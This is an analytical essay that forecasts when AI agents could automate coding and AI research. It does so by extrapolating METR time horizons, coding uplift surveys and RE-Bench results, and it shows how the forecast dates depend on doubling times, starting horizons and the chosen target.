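### Splitting a long project into short tasks

The best argument for a shorter target is that long projects consist of shorter ones. Cotra points out that longer work tends to divide more easily. An hour of debugging hardly divides. A day-long task, such as writing a simple browser game, divides a little better, but its parts keep affecting one another. A month-long software project often divides well. One person can build an online shop's checkout while another builds the page for managing its stock, using a design document that explains how the parts fit together.

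If most long projects are like this, few tasks inherently take a year. Agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could then work on projects of any size. Some would manage and divide up the work, others would do the pieces, and all would keep records so that none had to remember the whole project. Agents can keep much more detailed records than people do because they are cheap to run and tedious work doesn't wear them down.

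Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, but might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. People on a well-organised project still benefit from understanding the whole of it, and it is hard to divide a project so cleanly that they don't need to. Cotra suggests that dividing a six-month project this way might take two months.

On those numbers, splitting the project lowers the required horizon by a factor of three, or 1.6 doublings, but not to 80 hours. The planning would take two months, or 333 hours, so an agent with an 80-hour horizon would probably fail at it. An agent with a 333-hour horizon might manage it, and could then direct a project of 1,000 hours.

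The argument also depends on the word "consistently". A 960-hour project can be divided into twelve 80-hour pieces. If an agent has an independent 50% chance of getting each piece right, it completes about one project in 4,100. At 95% per piece, it completes a little more than half. Checking and retrying would help a lot, but only if the wrong pieces can be identified.

There is some evidence that splitting works when the specification is very precise. By early 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, both imperfect, that would each take a person weeks or months. Cotra concluded that agents already had horizons of over a hundred hours on certain extremely well-specified tasks, although the best measured horizon was then about 12 hours. A compiler is an especially favorable case because the language's rules define in advance what each part must do.

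Research is usually harder to split. A developer can list the parts of an online shop before building it, but in research the result of one experiment often determines whether the next is worth running. Some parts of research are easy to split, such as testing the same method on twenty models, but deciding what to do when it works on only seven of them is not. Cotra's example of a possible true year-long task is a mathematician struggling with a hard conjecture until a breakthrough comes, and the more exploratory parts of AI research are more like that than like building a shop.

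Cotra also describes a colleague's proposal to measure a task by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the time one person would need. The two measures are similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours but could diverge quickly for longer ones. If team time determines how difficult a task is for AI, and a team can finish a 1,000-hour project in 200 hours, an agent needs only the skill for a 200-hour task to complete that project. Time horizons measured by one person's time would then start growing faster than exponentially, and agents would reach the work-month and work-year targets closer together in time than the number of doublings between them implies.

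### Whether any finite horizon would be enough

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project moved away from time horizons as its main way to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to that milestone, or even whether any finite horizon does. They also observed that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is, which leads to vastly different forecasts.

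A finite target could fail because the horizon becomes infinite. This would happen if an agent noticed and repaired its mistakes so well that its success rate levelled off at 60%, since no task would then be long enough to bring it down to 50%. Kwa and colleagues accept that a future AGI could technically have an infinite horizon. METR's standard curve cannot represent this, because it always falls toward zero as tasks get longer. The fit would instead give some large finite horizon, determined mostly by the slope of the curve.

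An agent could match people without an infinite horizon, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. If it failed in the same pattern as METR's baseliners, its 50% horizon would be finite.

More seriously, a company's decision about its engineers depends on things that the horizon doesn't measure. Agents that are fast, cheap and numerous may be worth more than a human team even if the team can do longer tasks. On the other hand, agents could have a very long horizon on tasks with clear instructions and still be unable to work out what a vague request means. In that case, no horizon on METR's tasks would be long enough to make up for the missing skill.

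### From horizons to uplift

The group's preferred alternative extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. It needs the present uplift U₀, the time D in which uplift minus 1 doubles, and the uplift U* at which the Automated Coder arrives:

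time to Automated Coder = D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The AI Futures Project prefers this method mainly because the endpoint is less uncertain. In the median case of its full model, the required uplift is 32 instead of 20, but using 32 in the simple formula adds only three and a half months. For comparison, changing the horizon requirement from one work-month to three work-years adds 5.2 doublings, or 21 months if the horizon doubles every four months.

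The method moves most of the uncertainty from the endpoint to the starting point, the present uplift, which is much harder to estimate. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study with estimates of 1.04 to 1.2 and an April 2026 survey of Anthropic employees with an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a present uplift of 1.2 means a wait of 33 months, while an uplift of 4 means 13.

Two known problems make both of these uplift estimates too low. In February, METR (2026) reported that more developers were refusing to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the study was missing some of the people who expected AI to help most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed also said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time each task takes no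 longer shows how much they get done.

The forecasters acknowledge that the employees' own estimates are probably too high. Epoch AI instead used language models to estimate how long 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, would have needed to do their work without AI. The estimates suggest that in the second quarter of 2026, the contributors did more than 24 hours' worth of such work on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. This fits with rising uplift, but Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

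The doubling time also comes partly from the surveys. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25 with a model released in September 2025 and 4 with Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to around three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-run capability trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to other researchers. The two survey figures are not closely comparable because the earlier one is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding agent and the later one is a geometric mean.

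The group still gives time horizons some weight because they are easier to measure than uplift, and it added a third method based on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgment, and they admit they may have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

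### Automated coding and the choice of experiments

Correctly predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive would not be enough to predict when AI research will be automated, because a company could do without software engineers and still need people to choose the experiments. Many researchers expect the gap between the two to be short. Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 described a progression from better coding to autonomous research, and one said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D".

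The gap could matter because speeding up only part of a researcher's work limits the overall speed-up. Suppose a researcher spends half their time on coding and agents make that part 20 times faster. The researcher then finishes the same work in 52.5% of the time, which is only about 1.9 times faster. One risk METR looks for in its evaluations is AI that makes researchers more than ten times faster than they would be without it. To reach that speed-up, agents would have to take over more than 90% of the work, even if they did their share instantly.

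The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because researchers would change what they do. If writing code took almost no effort, they would test ideas they now drop as too much trouble. But experiments also need computing time, and Rein notes that a shortage of computing power could hold back progress even if AI supplied far more labour. If agents can write the code for a hundred experiments but the company has enough computing power to run only ten, choosing the right ten becomes more valuable.

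Forecasters call this skill research taste. Cotra wrote in early 2026 that automating AI research would take surprising progress in research judgment and creativity, and put the chance of full automation by the end of the year at about 10%. Evidence since then is mixed. According to the AI Futures Project, preliminary results from P-Zero Research indicate that Claude Opus 5 matches expert humans in research taste on verifiable tasks. But Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models designed evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful.

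In their November update, Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher directly. Their simple extrapolations use measures such as research taste, employees' estimates of uplift and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, but not time horizons. They consider a 1.7-fold acceleration of AI progress much more significant than making employees 1.7 times as productive. A time-horizon target can help to date the automation of coding, but dating the automation of AI research as a whole also requires estimating how quickly models are getting better at choosing experiments and how much computing power there will be to run them.

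## How the forecast date depends on the doubling time

The forecast date depends mostly on the doubling time when the target horizon is many doublings away, but an error in the present horizon or the target can matter just as much when few doublings remain. The one-month target was about eight doublings away at the end of 2024. If GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of 40 hours is right, the target is now about two doublings away.

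### Two kinds of error

The time to crossing is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left:

time to crossing = D × n, where n = log₂(H*/H₀)

If the true doubling time is one month longer than the forecaster assumed, the forecast date moves one month later for each remaining doubling. That is eight months with eight doublings left and two months with two left.

Now suppose the doubling time is right, but the present horizon is really k times shorter than the forecaster assumed. The time to crossing becomes

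D × log₂(k × H*/H₀) = D × n + D × log₂(k)

If the target or the present horizon is off by a factor of k, the forecast date moves by D × log₂(k), where D is the doubling time, however far away the target is. An error by a factor of 2 moves the date by one doubling time, and an error by a factor of 10 moves it by about 3.3 doubling times. Making the target k times longer delays the date by as much as making the present horizon k times shorter.

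If n doublings remain and the true doubling time is longer than assumed by a fraction r, the delay is the same as from misjudging the horizon by a factor of 2^(n × r). For example, a doubling time 25% longer than assumed causes the same delay as a fourfold error in the horizon when eight doublings remain, and the same delay as a 1.4-fold error when two remain.

### METR's 2025 example

Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which came out in December 2024 and had a 50% horizon of 39 minutes. One work-month is 167 hours (10,020 minutes), which is 257 times as long, or almost exactly eight doublings. At 218 days per doubling, the horizon would reach one work-month about 4.8 years after o1's release, in September 2029.

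If the doubling time were twice as long, the wait would also be twice as long, which would add 4.8 years. If o1's horizon were really half as long, the agents would need one more doubling, which would add only 0.6 years.

A tenfold overestimate of the horizon would delay the forecast date by two years, so Kwa and colleagues could make a forecast despite their doubts about the absolute measurements. They wrote that even if the measurements were off by a factor of 10, the trend would lead in under a decade to agents that could do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks.

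### The range in the 2025 forecast

To get a range of dates, Kwa and colleagues randomly changed their data 10,000 times for each of several sources of error and recalculated the date of a one-month horizon each time. They resampled the tasks, the agents' runs and the models. They also varied how they weighted tasks and how strongly they regularised the curves. To represent noise in the human times, they multiplied each task's length by a random factor drawn from the differences they saw between people.

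The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. (The paper's introduction gives a wider range, up to mid-2031.) Uncertainty in the doubling time alone can reproduce most of that width. The trend line stood at about 49 minutes in February 2025, 7.7 doublings below the target. The 95% interval for the doubling time, 166 to 240 days, then gives dates from August 2028 to March 2030.

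Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and the possibility that the results would not carry over to real work, neither of which the simulation covered. They also ran a version with only the models from 2024 and 2025. It put half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in it.

The less trusted version of the forecast now looks more accurate. At the current pace, agents would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027, about a year before the main forecast interval starts. That interval was too narrow because every simulated trend was a slight variation on the growth since 2019, which had a doubling time of seven months. Resampling the tasks or the models could not reduce that to less than four months.

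### The same calculation in November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues now estimate that horizons double every 3.6 months, and a simple extension of their trend reaches 200 hours in July 2027. A 200-hour task is about 20% longer than a work-month and about as long as the longest tasks in their suite.

The table starts from the 50% horizon of 40 hours inferred from Faisal's report and dates it to 20 November 2026, the day METR published its results. The doubling times are METR's estimate, the two ends of its 95% interval, and the long-run rate from 2025.

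| Target | Doublings left | D = 2.1 months | D = 3.6 months | D = 4.9 months | D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours (work week) | 0 | reached | reached | reached | reached |
| 167 hours (work-month) | 2.1 | March 2027 | July 2027 | September 2027 | February 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (work-year) | 5.6 | November 2027 | July 2028 | March 2029 | March 2030 |

The starting date is open to question. Malo and colleagues list GPT-6 Astra among the models released in September 2026, and counting from then would make every date about two months earlier. But METR's date of July 2027 for reaching 200 hours supports the later start, because a trend that doubles every 3.6 months and reaches 200 hours in that month passes through 40 hours between late October and late November 2026. GPT-6 Astra would then be somewhat above the trend line, as record-setting models often are.

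All these dates are for a 50% success rate. If the 80% horizon is a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, reaching a one-work-month horizon at 80% success takes 2.3 more doublings. At METR's estimated pace, that moves the date from July 2027 to March 2028.

Malo and colleagues made a similar extrapolation from METR's older data, to 8, 40, 167 and 2,000 hours. They resampled the models 10,000 times but left the tasks unchanged, so their ranges reflect uncertainty from the sample of models but not from METR's choice of tasks. They also left out models with measured horizons above 16 hours. Their 95% interval for the doubling time is 102 to 154 days. Applying that interval to the 40-hour starting value gives a work-month date between June and October 2027, a narrower range than METR's interval gives.

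The forecast for a one-month horizon has therefore moved from September 2029, in the o1 example, to July 2027. About 19 of those 26 months come from growth that has already happened. At 218 days per doubling, o1's 39-minute horizon would have grown to 6.3 hours by November 2026, 2.7 doublings short of 40 hours. The other seven months come from assuming that the last two doublings will also be fast. If the 40-hour figure is right, someone who expects growth to return to the old rate immediately should still expect a one-month horizon in early 2028.

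### What matters with two doublings left

Raising the doubling time from 2.1 to 4.9 months, the two ends of METR's interval, delays the work-month date by about six months. If eight doublings remained, the same change would delay it by 22 months.

An error in the starting value now has a comparable effect. At METR's estimated pace, the work-month date is October 2027 if GPT-6 Astra's true horizon is 20 hours and March 2027 if it is 80 hours. Errors of this size are common. Cotra cites an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which spans 3.6 doublings. That much uncertainty in the starting value would spread the work-month date over 13 months. METR's longer tasks should reduce this problem, but how much depends on how well METR knows the time humans take to complete them.

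ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error that puts every horizon off by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of 218 days, this error would move the forecast date by nearly nine months, which is 15% of the 4.8-year wait in the o1 example. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it moves the date by only a little over four months, but that is more than half of the remaining wait.

The choice of target horizon affects the forecast date most. At METR's estimated pace, changing the target from a work-month to a work-year delays the date by 13 months, more than twice the effect of the whole interval for the doubling time. Two forecasters who agree on every measurement can therefore disagree by a year because one thinks automating research requires a longer horizon. Another year of data on the doubling time would do little to resolve that disagreement.

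### A discount for real work

A forecaster may think that an agent's horizon is much shorter on real research than on METR's tasks. The simplest way to account for this is to divide the measured horizon by a constant.

A discount of 30 is close to the ratios Naam calculates at 80% success, which are 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. It reduces the 40-hour horizon to 80 minutes. Making up the difference takes 4.9 doublings, or about 18 months at 3.6 months each, which moves the work-month date from July 2027 to December 2028. Keeping the measured horizon and raising the target from one work-month to 5,000 hours, or two and a half work-years, would delay the date by the same amount.

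The delay depends on the logarithm of the discount, so the discount doesn't have to be very precise. Using Naam's ratio for Google instead of the one for OpenAI adds only about a month, and doubling the discount from 30 to 60 adds only 3.6 months. Whether to apply a large discount at all matters much more than its exact size.

A large discount also makes the doubling time important again, because it leaves seven doublings instead of two. The date for a month of real work ranges from February 2028 to September 2029 across METR's interval. A forecaster who doubts that benchmark results carry over to research has almost as many doublings left to extrapolate as Kwa and colleagues had in 2025.

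The 18-month delay assumes that horizons on real work grow as fast as horizons on METR's tasks. If they grow at a different rate, the time to crossing is

D_real × log₂(k × H*/H₀)

where k is the present discount and D_real is the doubling time on real work. With a discount of 30 and a real-work doubling time of 5.4 months, half as long again as METR's, a month of real work becomes possible in January 2030. That is 13 months later than with equal growth. The slower rate applies to all seven doublings, including the two that the benchmark trend also has left.

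In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on their tidier and messier tasks, which gives some support to the assumption of equal growth. Naam disagrees and argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark extrapolations predict. His evidence covers only four months at one company, but if the difference lasts, December 2028 is too early. The equal-growth figure is still useful as an estimate of the delay caused by a known gap between benchmarks and real work, before any adjustment for growth in that gap.

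### Why a crossing date is not an automation date

METR dates each model by its announcement, but the developer has the model before then, so the horizon crosses the threshold earlier inside the company. A given lead lengthens the horizon more when the trend is faster. If a company's internal models are three months ahead of its public ones, their horizon is 1.8 times as long at a doubling time of 3.6 months, but only 1.35 times as long at seven months. This matters especially for AI research, because the companies that have the unreleased models would also use them to do the research.

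Outsiders may learn of the crossing late, because METR can take a while to publish its results and skips some releases. The trend line also rises smoothly, while actual time horizons jump when new models are released. If the line reaches 167 hours in July 2027, for example, a model with a 120-hour horizon could come out that spring and one with a 250-hour horizon in the autumn, with nothing released in July.

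An agent that can do a task may still not be worth using. Kwa and colleagues point out that an agent is competitive only if its total cost, including the time someone spends reviewing its work, is lower than the cost of having an experienced employee do the task. They found that, for repairs to METR's own software, the code's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review an attempt and contractors took 8.

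Three of the six repairs took a maintainer five minutes. At a 50% success rate, an agent saves an average of 2.5 minutes on such a repair, which is less than the review takes. On a 20-minute repair, it saves an average of ten minutes and is worth using. On a month-long project, it could save far more time, but checking the result could also take far longer.

The price of running the models is probably a smaller obstacle. Malo and colleagues report that the cheapest run to solve at least 60% of the tasks on Aider, a coding benchmark, cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 in August 2025. But they also list costs that remain after an agent has written the software, such as checking it, connecting it to other systems, maintaining it, and dealing with failures. They leave open whether more capable agents will reduce these costs too.

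Companies also take time to change how they work. If organisations were replacing purchased software with software built by agents, the share of purchased software should be falling. In the US investment data that Malo and colleagues examined, the share of packaged software rose from 46.3% in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while the share of in-house software fell slightly. The data measure in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so they would not show whether the same staff were building more with agents. In a 2026 survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product because it could build the functionality with coding agents.

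AI companies will probably adopt agents faster than this, since their engineers build the agents and already use them every day, but the agents' work still has to be good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

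Some forecasts try to date the change in the company directly. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they define it by whether a company would give up its human researchers. That depends on costs and the quality of the agents' judgment as well as on the length of the tasks they can do. The work-month date in the table also falls in 2027 for every doubling time in METR's interval. But agents could reach the one-month horizon on schedule while the company still needs people to choose projects and check results, so reaching it would not by itself confirm the forecast by Lifland and colleagues.

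## Machine-learning research tasks compared with other fields

The July 2027 date for a one-month horizon comes from METR's suite of mostly software tasks. Machine-learning research engineering (building, training and speeding up models) seems to fit the same trend, at least when a task has a clear score. Some other fields do not fit it. In 2025, horizons for operating a computer by sight were up to 100 times shorter than those for software, and the horizon for driving took about five times as long to double.

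### What RE-Bench asks for

RE-Bench is the part of METR's suite that most resembles AI research. It has seven problems, and the solver has eight hours on each to get the best possible score.

| Environment | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a script that fine-tunes a language model run faster without changing its behavior | Log of the running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write graphics-processor code that computes running totals over a very long list | Log of the running time |
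| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose internal representations of words are in the wrong order | log(loss − 1.5) |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Predict the best model size and number of training steps for a large training run, using only runs less than a fiftieth as big | Loss at the predicted settings, plus the error in the predicted loss |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a model that predicts text without using division or exponentiation | log(loss − 1.5) |
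| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn GPT-2 into a good chatbot | How often another model prefers its answers to those of two reference models |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming contest problems in the language Rust | Share of 175 unseen problems solved |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Because the scores use logarithms, equal proportional gains count equally. Cutting the loss from 2.5 to 2.0 improves the score as much as cutting it from 2.0 to 1.75, because each step halves the distance from 1.5. Halving a program's running time likewise improves the score by the same amount whether the program took an hour or a minute.

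The human experts came from the same pool as METR's other baseliners. They could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

In 2024, METR found that agents scored higher than human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored higher when both had longer. The experts' greater gain from extra time matters more for forecasting month-long projects than the two-hour result does, but the models tested are now two years old.

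### Turning a score into a pass

Calculating a time horizon requires a task length and a success rate, and RE-Bench provides neither directly. Every expert had the same eight hours, and none finished, because a script can usually be made a little faster. METR therefore uses the experts' average score after about eight hours as the pass mark. Roughly half of the experts presumably scored below it, so an expert with eight hours would pass about half the time.

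A different pass mark can give a very different horizon. Suppose a script takes 40 minutes to run. On average, people get it down to 20 minutes after two hours of work and to 10 minutes after eight. An agent makes six attempts, and its scripts run in 9, 11, 13, 15, 18 and 25 minutes.

The same attempts give different horizons depending on the pass mark. If the pass mark is 10 minutes, this is an eight-hour task and the agent passes once in six attempts. The odds of success are one to five, so with a slope of 1 the horizon is a fifth of eight hours, or 1.6 hours. If the pass mark is 20 minutes, it is a two-hour task and the agent passes five times out of six. The odds are five to one, so the horizon is five times two hours, or 10 hours. The numbers are invented, but the agent behaves like those of 2024, which quickly matched what people could do in two hours and then fell behind.

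METR fits its curve to many tasks, which reduces the effect of any one pass mark. The RE-Bench pass mark still mattered for long horizons, because about half of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the first version of the suite came from RE-Bench. The experts' use of AI tools probably lowered the horizon estimates, since higher human scores raise the pass mark and agents then pass less often.

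RE-Bench also cannot produce a horizon by itself, since all its tasks have the same length. An agent that passes 80% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 32 hours if the slope is 1 and 128 hours if the slope is 0.5. Estimating the slope requires tasks of different lengths, so RE-Bench results alone can only show whether the horizon is above or below eight hours.

### Where current models stand

By early 2026, the time horizon for machine-learning engineering was above that for software in general. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always passed the public RE-Bench tasks, and its overall horizon fell sharply when they were excluded, so they were easier for it than METR's other long tasks. These results show no sign that machine-learning engineering lags behind.

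But the test is generous to the model. Its tasks are public, although METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, and two involve improving GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, which are now very old models.

Once agents pass a task nearly every time, pass rates no longer show which model is better, but the underlying scores still can. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that used scores this way. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a fine-tuning script, the same kind of job as Optimize LLM Foundry. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 as an assistant. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

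This result needs no pass mark because it compares the times at which two groups reach the same score. But it compares people working with one model to people working with another, so it doesn't give the horizon of either model working alone or the speed-up over having no AI.

For agents alone, METR now uses harder tasks. Its judgment that Claude Mythos 5.2 is a substantial step above Fable 5.1 rested mainly on what METR calls the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, named after a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Epoch AI has built a test called InnovationEval for the larger question of whether AI can automate AI research and development. The early evidence is that it can't yet, according to Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

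Progress on machine-learning tasks may also depend on the set-up. Epoch AI checked four measures for acceleration and found it in all but WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not recently used reinforcement learning to train models for that set-up. If so, the fast growth on METR's tasks comes partly from training on similar work, and models could improve more slowly at the parts of AI research that developers don't train them for.

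### Estimating horizons without timing people

The broadest comparison between fields is still METR's July 2025 study. It used existing results from nine benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some information about how long the tasks take people. The benchmarks covered a range of fields, including science questions, contest mathematics, programming, computer use, video and driving.

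METR changed its usual curve to allow for guessing:

p = c + (1 − c) × σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here c is the chance of getting the answer right by luck. It is 1/4 on a multiple-choice question with four options and 1/1000 on the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. With four options, a model whose horizon equals the task's length gets 62.5% right, because it solves half the questions and guesses correctly on a quarter of the rest.

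METR could estimate both the horizon h and the slope β for benchmarks with separate scores for individual tasks or for easy, medium and hard tasks. Many benchmarks have only one overall published percentage, which isn't enough to determine both. For these, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, at which the odds of failure multiply by about 1.8 each time task length doubles. It then searched for the horizon at which the predicted average score matched the real one.

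Estimating a time horizon from a benchmark score with an assumed slope works well near the middle of the score range and badly near the top. On a hypothetical benchmark with equal numbers of 10-minute, 40-minute and 160-minute tasks, a model that scores 50% has a horizon of 40 minutes whatever the slope. A model that scores 90% has a horizon of nearly 13 hours under the assumed slope, but 4.8 hours if the slope is twice as steep.

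METR found that the shortcut greatly overestimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, because the model scored high and the true slope there is much steeper than the assumed one. On METR's own suite, where the assumed slope is about right, the shortcut's estimates were usually within 25% of the full method's and always within a factor of two.

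The human times were also often rough. For LiveCodeBench, METR's Thomas Kwa used 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on how long such problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. For a mathematics benchmark, he timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right.

METR also raised its time estimates for some tasks to account for failed attempts, by counting the total time people would spend, one after another, until one succeeded. The AIME allows 180 minutes for 15 questions, and METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which makes the longest about 24 minutes. METR estimated that its reference contestant, who would rank around the top 250 in the United States, has a 10% chance of solving the last question. If that question is also the longest, and failed attempts take as long as successful ones, it counts as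 a four-hour task.

METR did not make this adjustment for its own suite, because it thought many human failures there happened for reasons that don't apply to models, such as people giving up. Software horizons may therefore look too short beside those for mathematics. Task lengths also depend on which people are used as the reference, and the same contest questions would count as much shorter if METR had used the best contestants.

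For driving, METR used a different method, based on Tesla drivers' reports of how far the self-driving software goes before a person takes over. If the failure rate is constant and the average time between failures is k, the 50% horizon is k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. Drivers may use the software only where they expect it to work well, which would make it look better than it is. But METR thinks Waymo, whose data it could not use, is probably far ahead of Tesla.

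### Where length hardly predicts difficulty

A time horizon means little if longer tasks aren't harder, so METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half the models.

Video questions failed this test because accuracy depended only weakly on video length. On Video-MME, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this figure reflects the weak relationship more than an impressive ability. METR considered whether irrelevant footage in the long videos explained the weak relationship. However, on CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video needed for the answer, GPT-4o-mini did about equally well however long those parts were.

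METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't require more steps. The question is the same length, and the model may need only a few moments from the video to answer it. In debugging, by contrast, more work usually means more chances to make a mistake.

Price was also a poor substitute for difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, where o1's success rate had no significant correlation with a job's price. METR found this surprising because the jobs seem to require skills so close to those in its own task suite.

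On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the time a question takes people seemed to predict its difficulty well for GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini did nearly as well on the slow questions as on the quick ones. A time horizon can therefore be usable in a field for a while and stop being usable as models improve.

Even where task length predicts difficulty, the rate varies between benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with length between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's tasks. On LiveCodeBench, difficulty rises steeply, even though most of its problems fall in or near that range. METR calculated that for the two suites to have the same slope, hard LiveCodeBench problems would have to take people 40 times as long as easy ones, which seems unlikely. Going from 8 minutes to 40 therefore adds more difficulty in contest programming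 than in METR's software tasks.

### Levels and growth rates

| Field | Date of figures | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research engineering, METR's first suite | 2025 | about 100 minutes | about 4 months |
| Software and research engineering, TH2 | November 2026 | about 40 hours | 3.6 months |
| Science questions, contest mathematics and contest programming | 2025 | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
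| Computer use by sight or through web pages | 2025 | about 1 to 2.5 minutes | similar to software |
| Driving (Tesla) | 2025 | – | about 20 months |
| Video questions | 2025 | not meaningful | – |

The computer-use horizon is based on METR's finding that horizons in computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in software and reasoning. The 40 hours for TH2 is the work week that Faisal relays, and the doubling time beside it is from Kinniment and colleagues. Cybersecurity has no row because METR's suite already includes it.

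The 2025 levels are out of date, particularly in mathematics. If computer-use horizons had doubled every four months from March 2025, they would have grown from 1–2.5 minutes to about 30–80 minutes by November 2026. Over the same period, horizons in a field with a 20-month doubling time would have doubled only once.

METR described computer use as about two years behind the reasoning fields. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take 23 months at four months each. The gap was partly due to trouble operating the interface, as well as the difficulty of the work. OSWorld is one of the two computer-use benchmarks, and its creators found that over 75% of the failures they examined involved clicking in the wrong place. People complete about 73% of OSWorld's tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems scored a little over 40% when Epoch AI compared them. Epoch AI contrasts computer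 use with finding information in long texts, where AI can quickly do what would take most people days of reading.

Growth rates are easier to compare across fields than levels, because they don't change if a field's human times are all off by the same factor. They still aren't fully comparable. METR warns that its estimated trends are fairly sensitive to the mix of task lengths, and people may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would make growth look faster than it is across all fields.

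### Which curve to extend

METR's software curve is the best one for forecasting the engineering part of AI research. Agents do at least as well on RE-Bench as on other long tasks, and the longest tasks in METR's suite come closest to the length of a research project. Science questions and contest problems also have clear answers, but they are far shorter than a project, so long horizons estimated from them depend more on extrapolation.

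The driving curve is irrelevant because AI research involves no driving. The relevance of the computer-use curve is less clear. Researchers look at graphs and use websites, but an agent can do most of the same work by typing commands and reading the numbers behind the graphs. A company that wants to automate research can also rebuild its tools so that the agent rarely has to click.

Automating a whole project requires every skill that can't be avoided in this way. METR makes this point about AI research specifically: the date depends on the rate of progress on the last skills to be automated. If each necessary skill i has its own horizon Hᵢ, doubling time Dᵢ and target Hᵢ*, then

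time to full automation = the largest value of Dᵢ × log₂(Hᵢ*/Hᵢ)

Suppose engineering has a 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, and that every skill needs a horizon of one work-month. Engineering would reach that horizon in about 7 months. The table shows how long a second skill would take under different assumptions.

| Second skill | Present horizon | Doubling time | Time to one work-month |
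|---|---|---|---|
| Behind, but growing as fast as engineering | 48 minutes | 3.6 months | 2.3 years |
| Level with engineering, but growing slowly | 40 hours | 20 months | 3.4 years |
| Behind and growing slowly | 48 minutes | 20 months | 12.8 years |

These cases are illustrations that take the 50-fold gap from computer use and the slow rate from driving. If research needed even one skill of this kind, the engineering date would matter little. In the last case, the forecast would be wrong by more than a decade even if the software trend continued exactly as expected.

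The calculation is probably too pessimistic because it assumes the same target for every skill. A month-long project may need coherent engineering for the whole month but graph reading for only a few minutes at a time. If the target for the lagging skill were one hour instead of 167, the 48-minute horizon would already be almost long enough. The skills that could significantly delay the date are those a project needs over long stretches, such as keeping a line of experiments on course when early results are confusing.

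According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), leading systems at the start of 2026 could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but still struggled to count objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in longer workflows. An agent can do a lot of AI research without the first two abilities, but it would have great difficulty running a month of experiments if it couldn't recover from errors.

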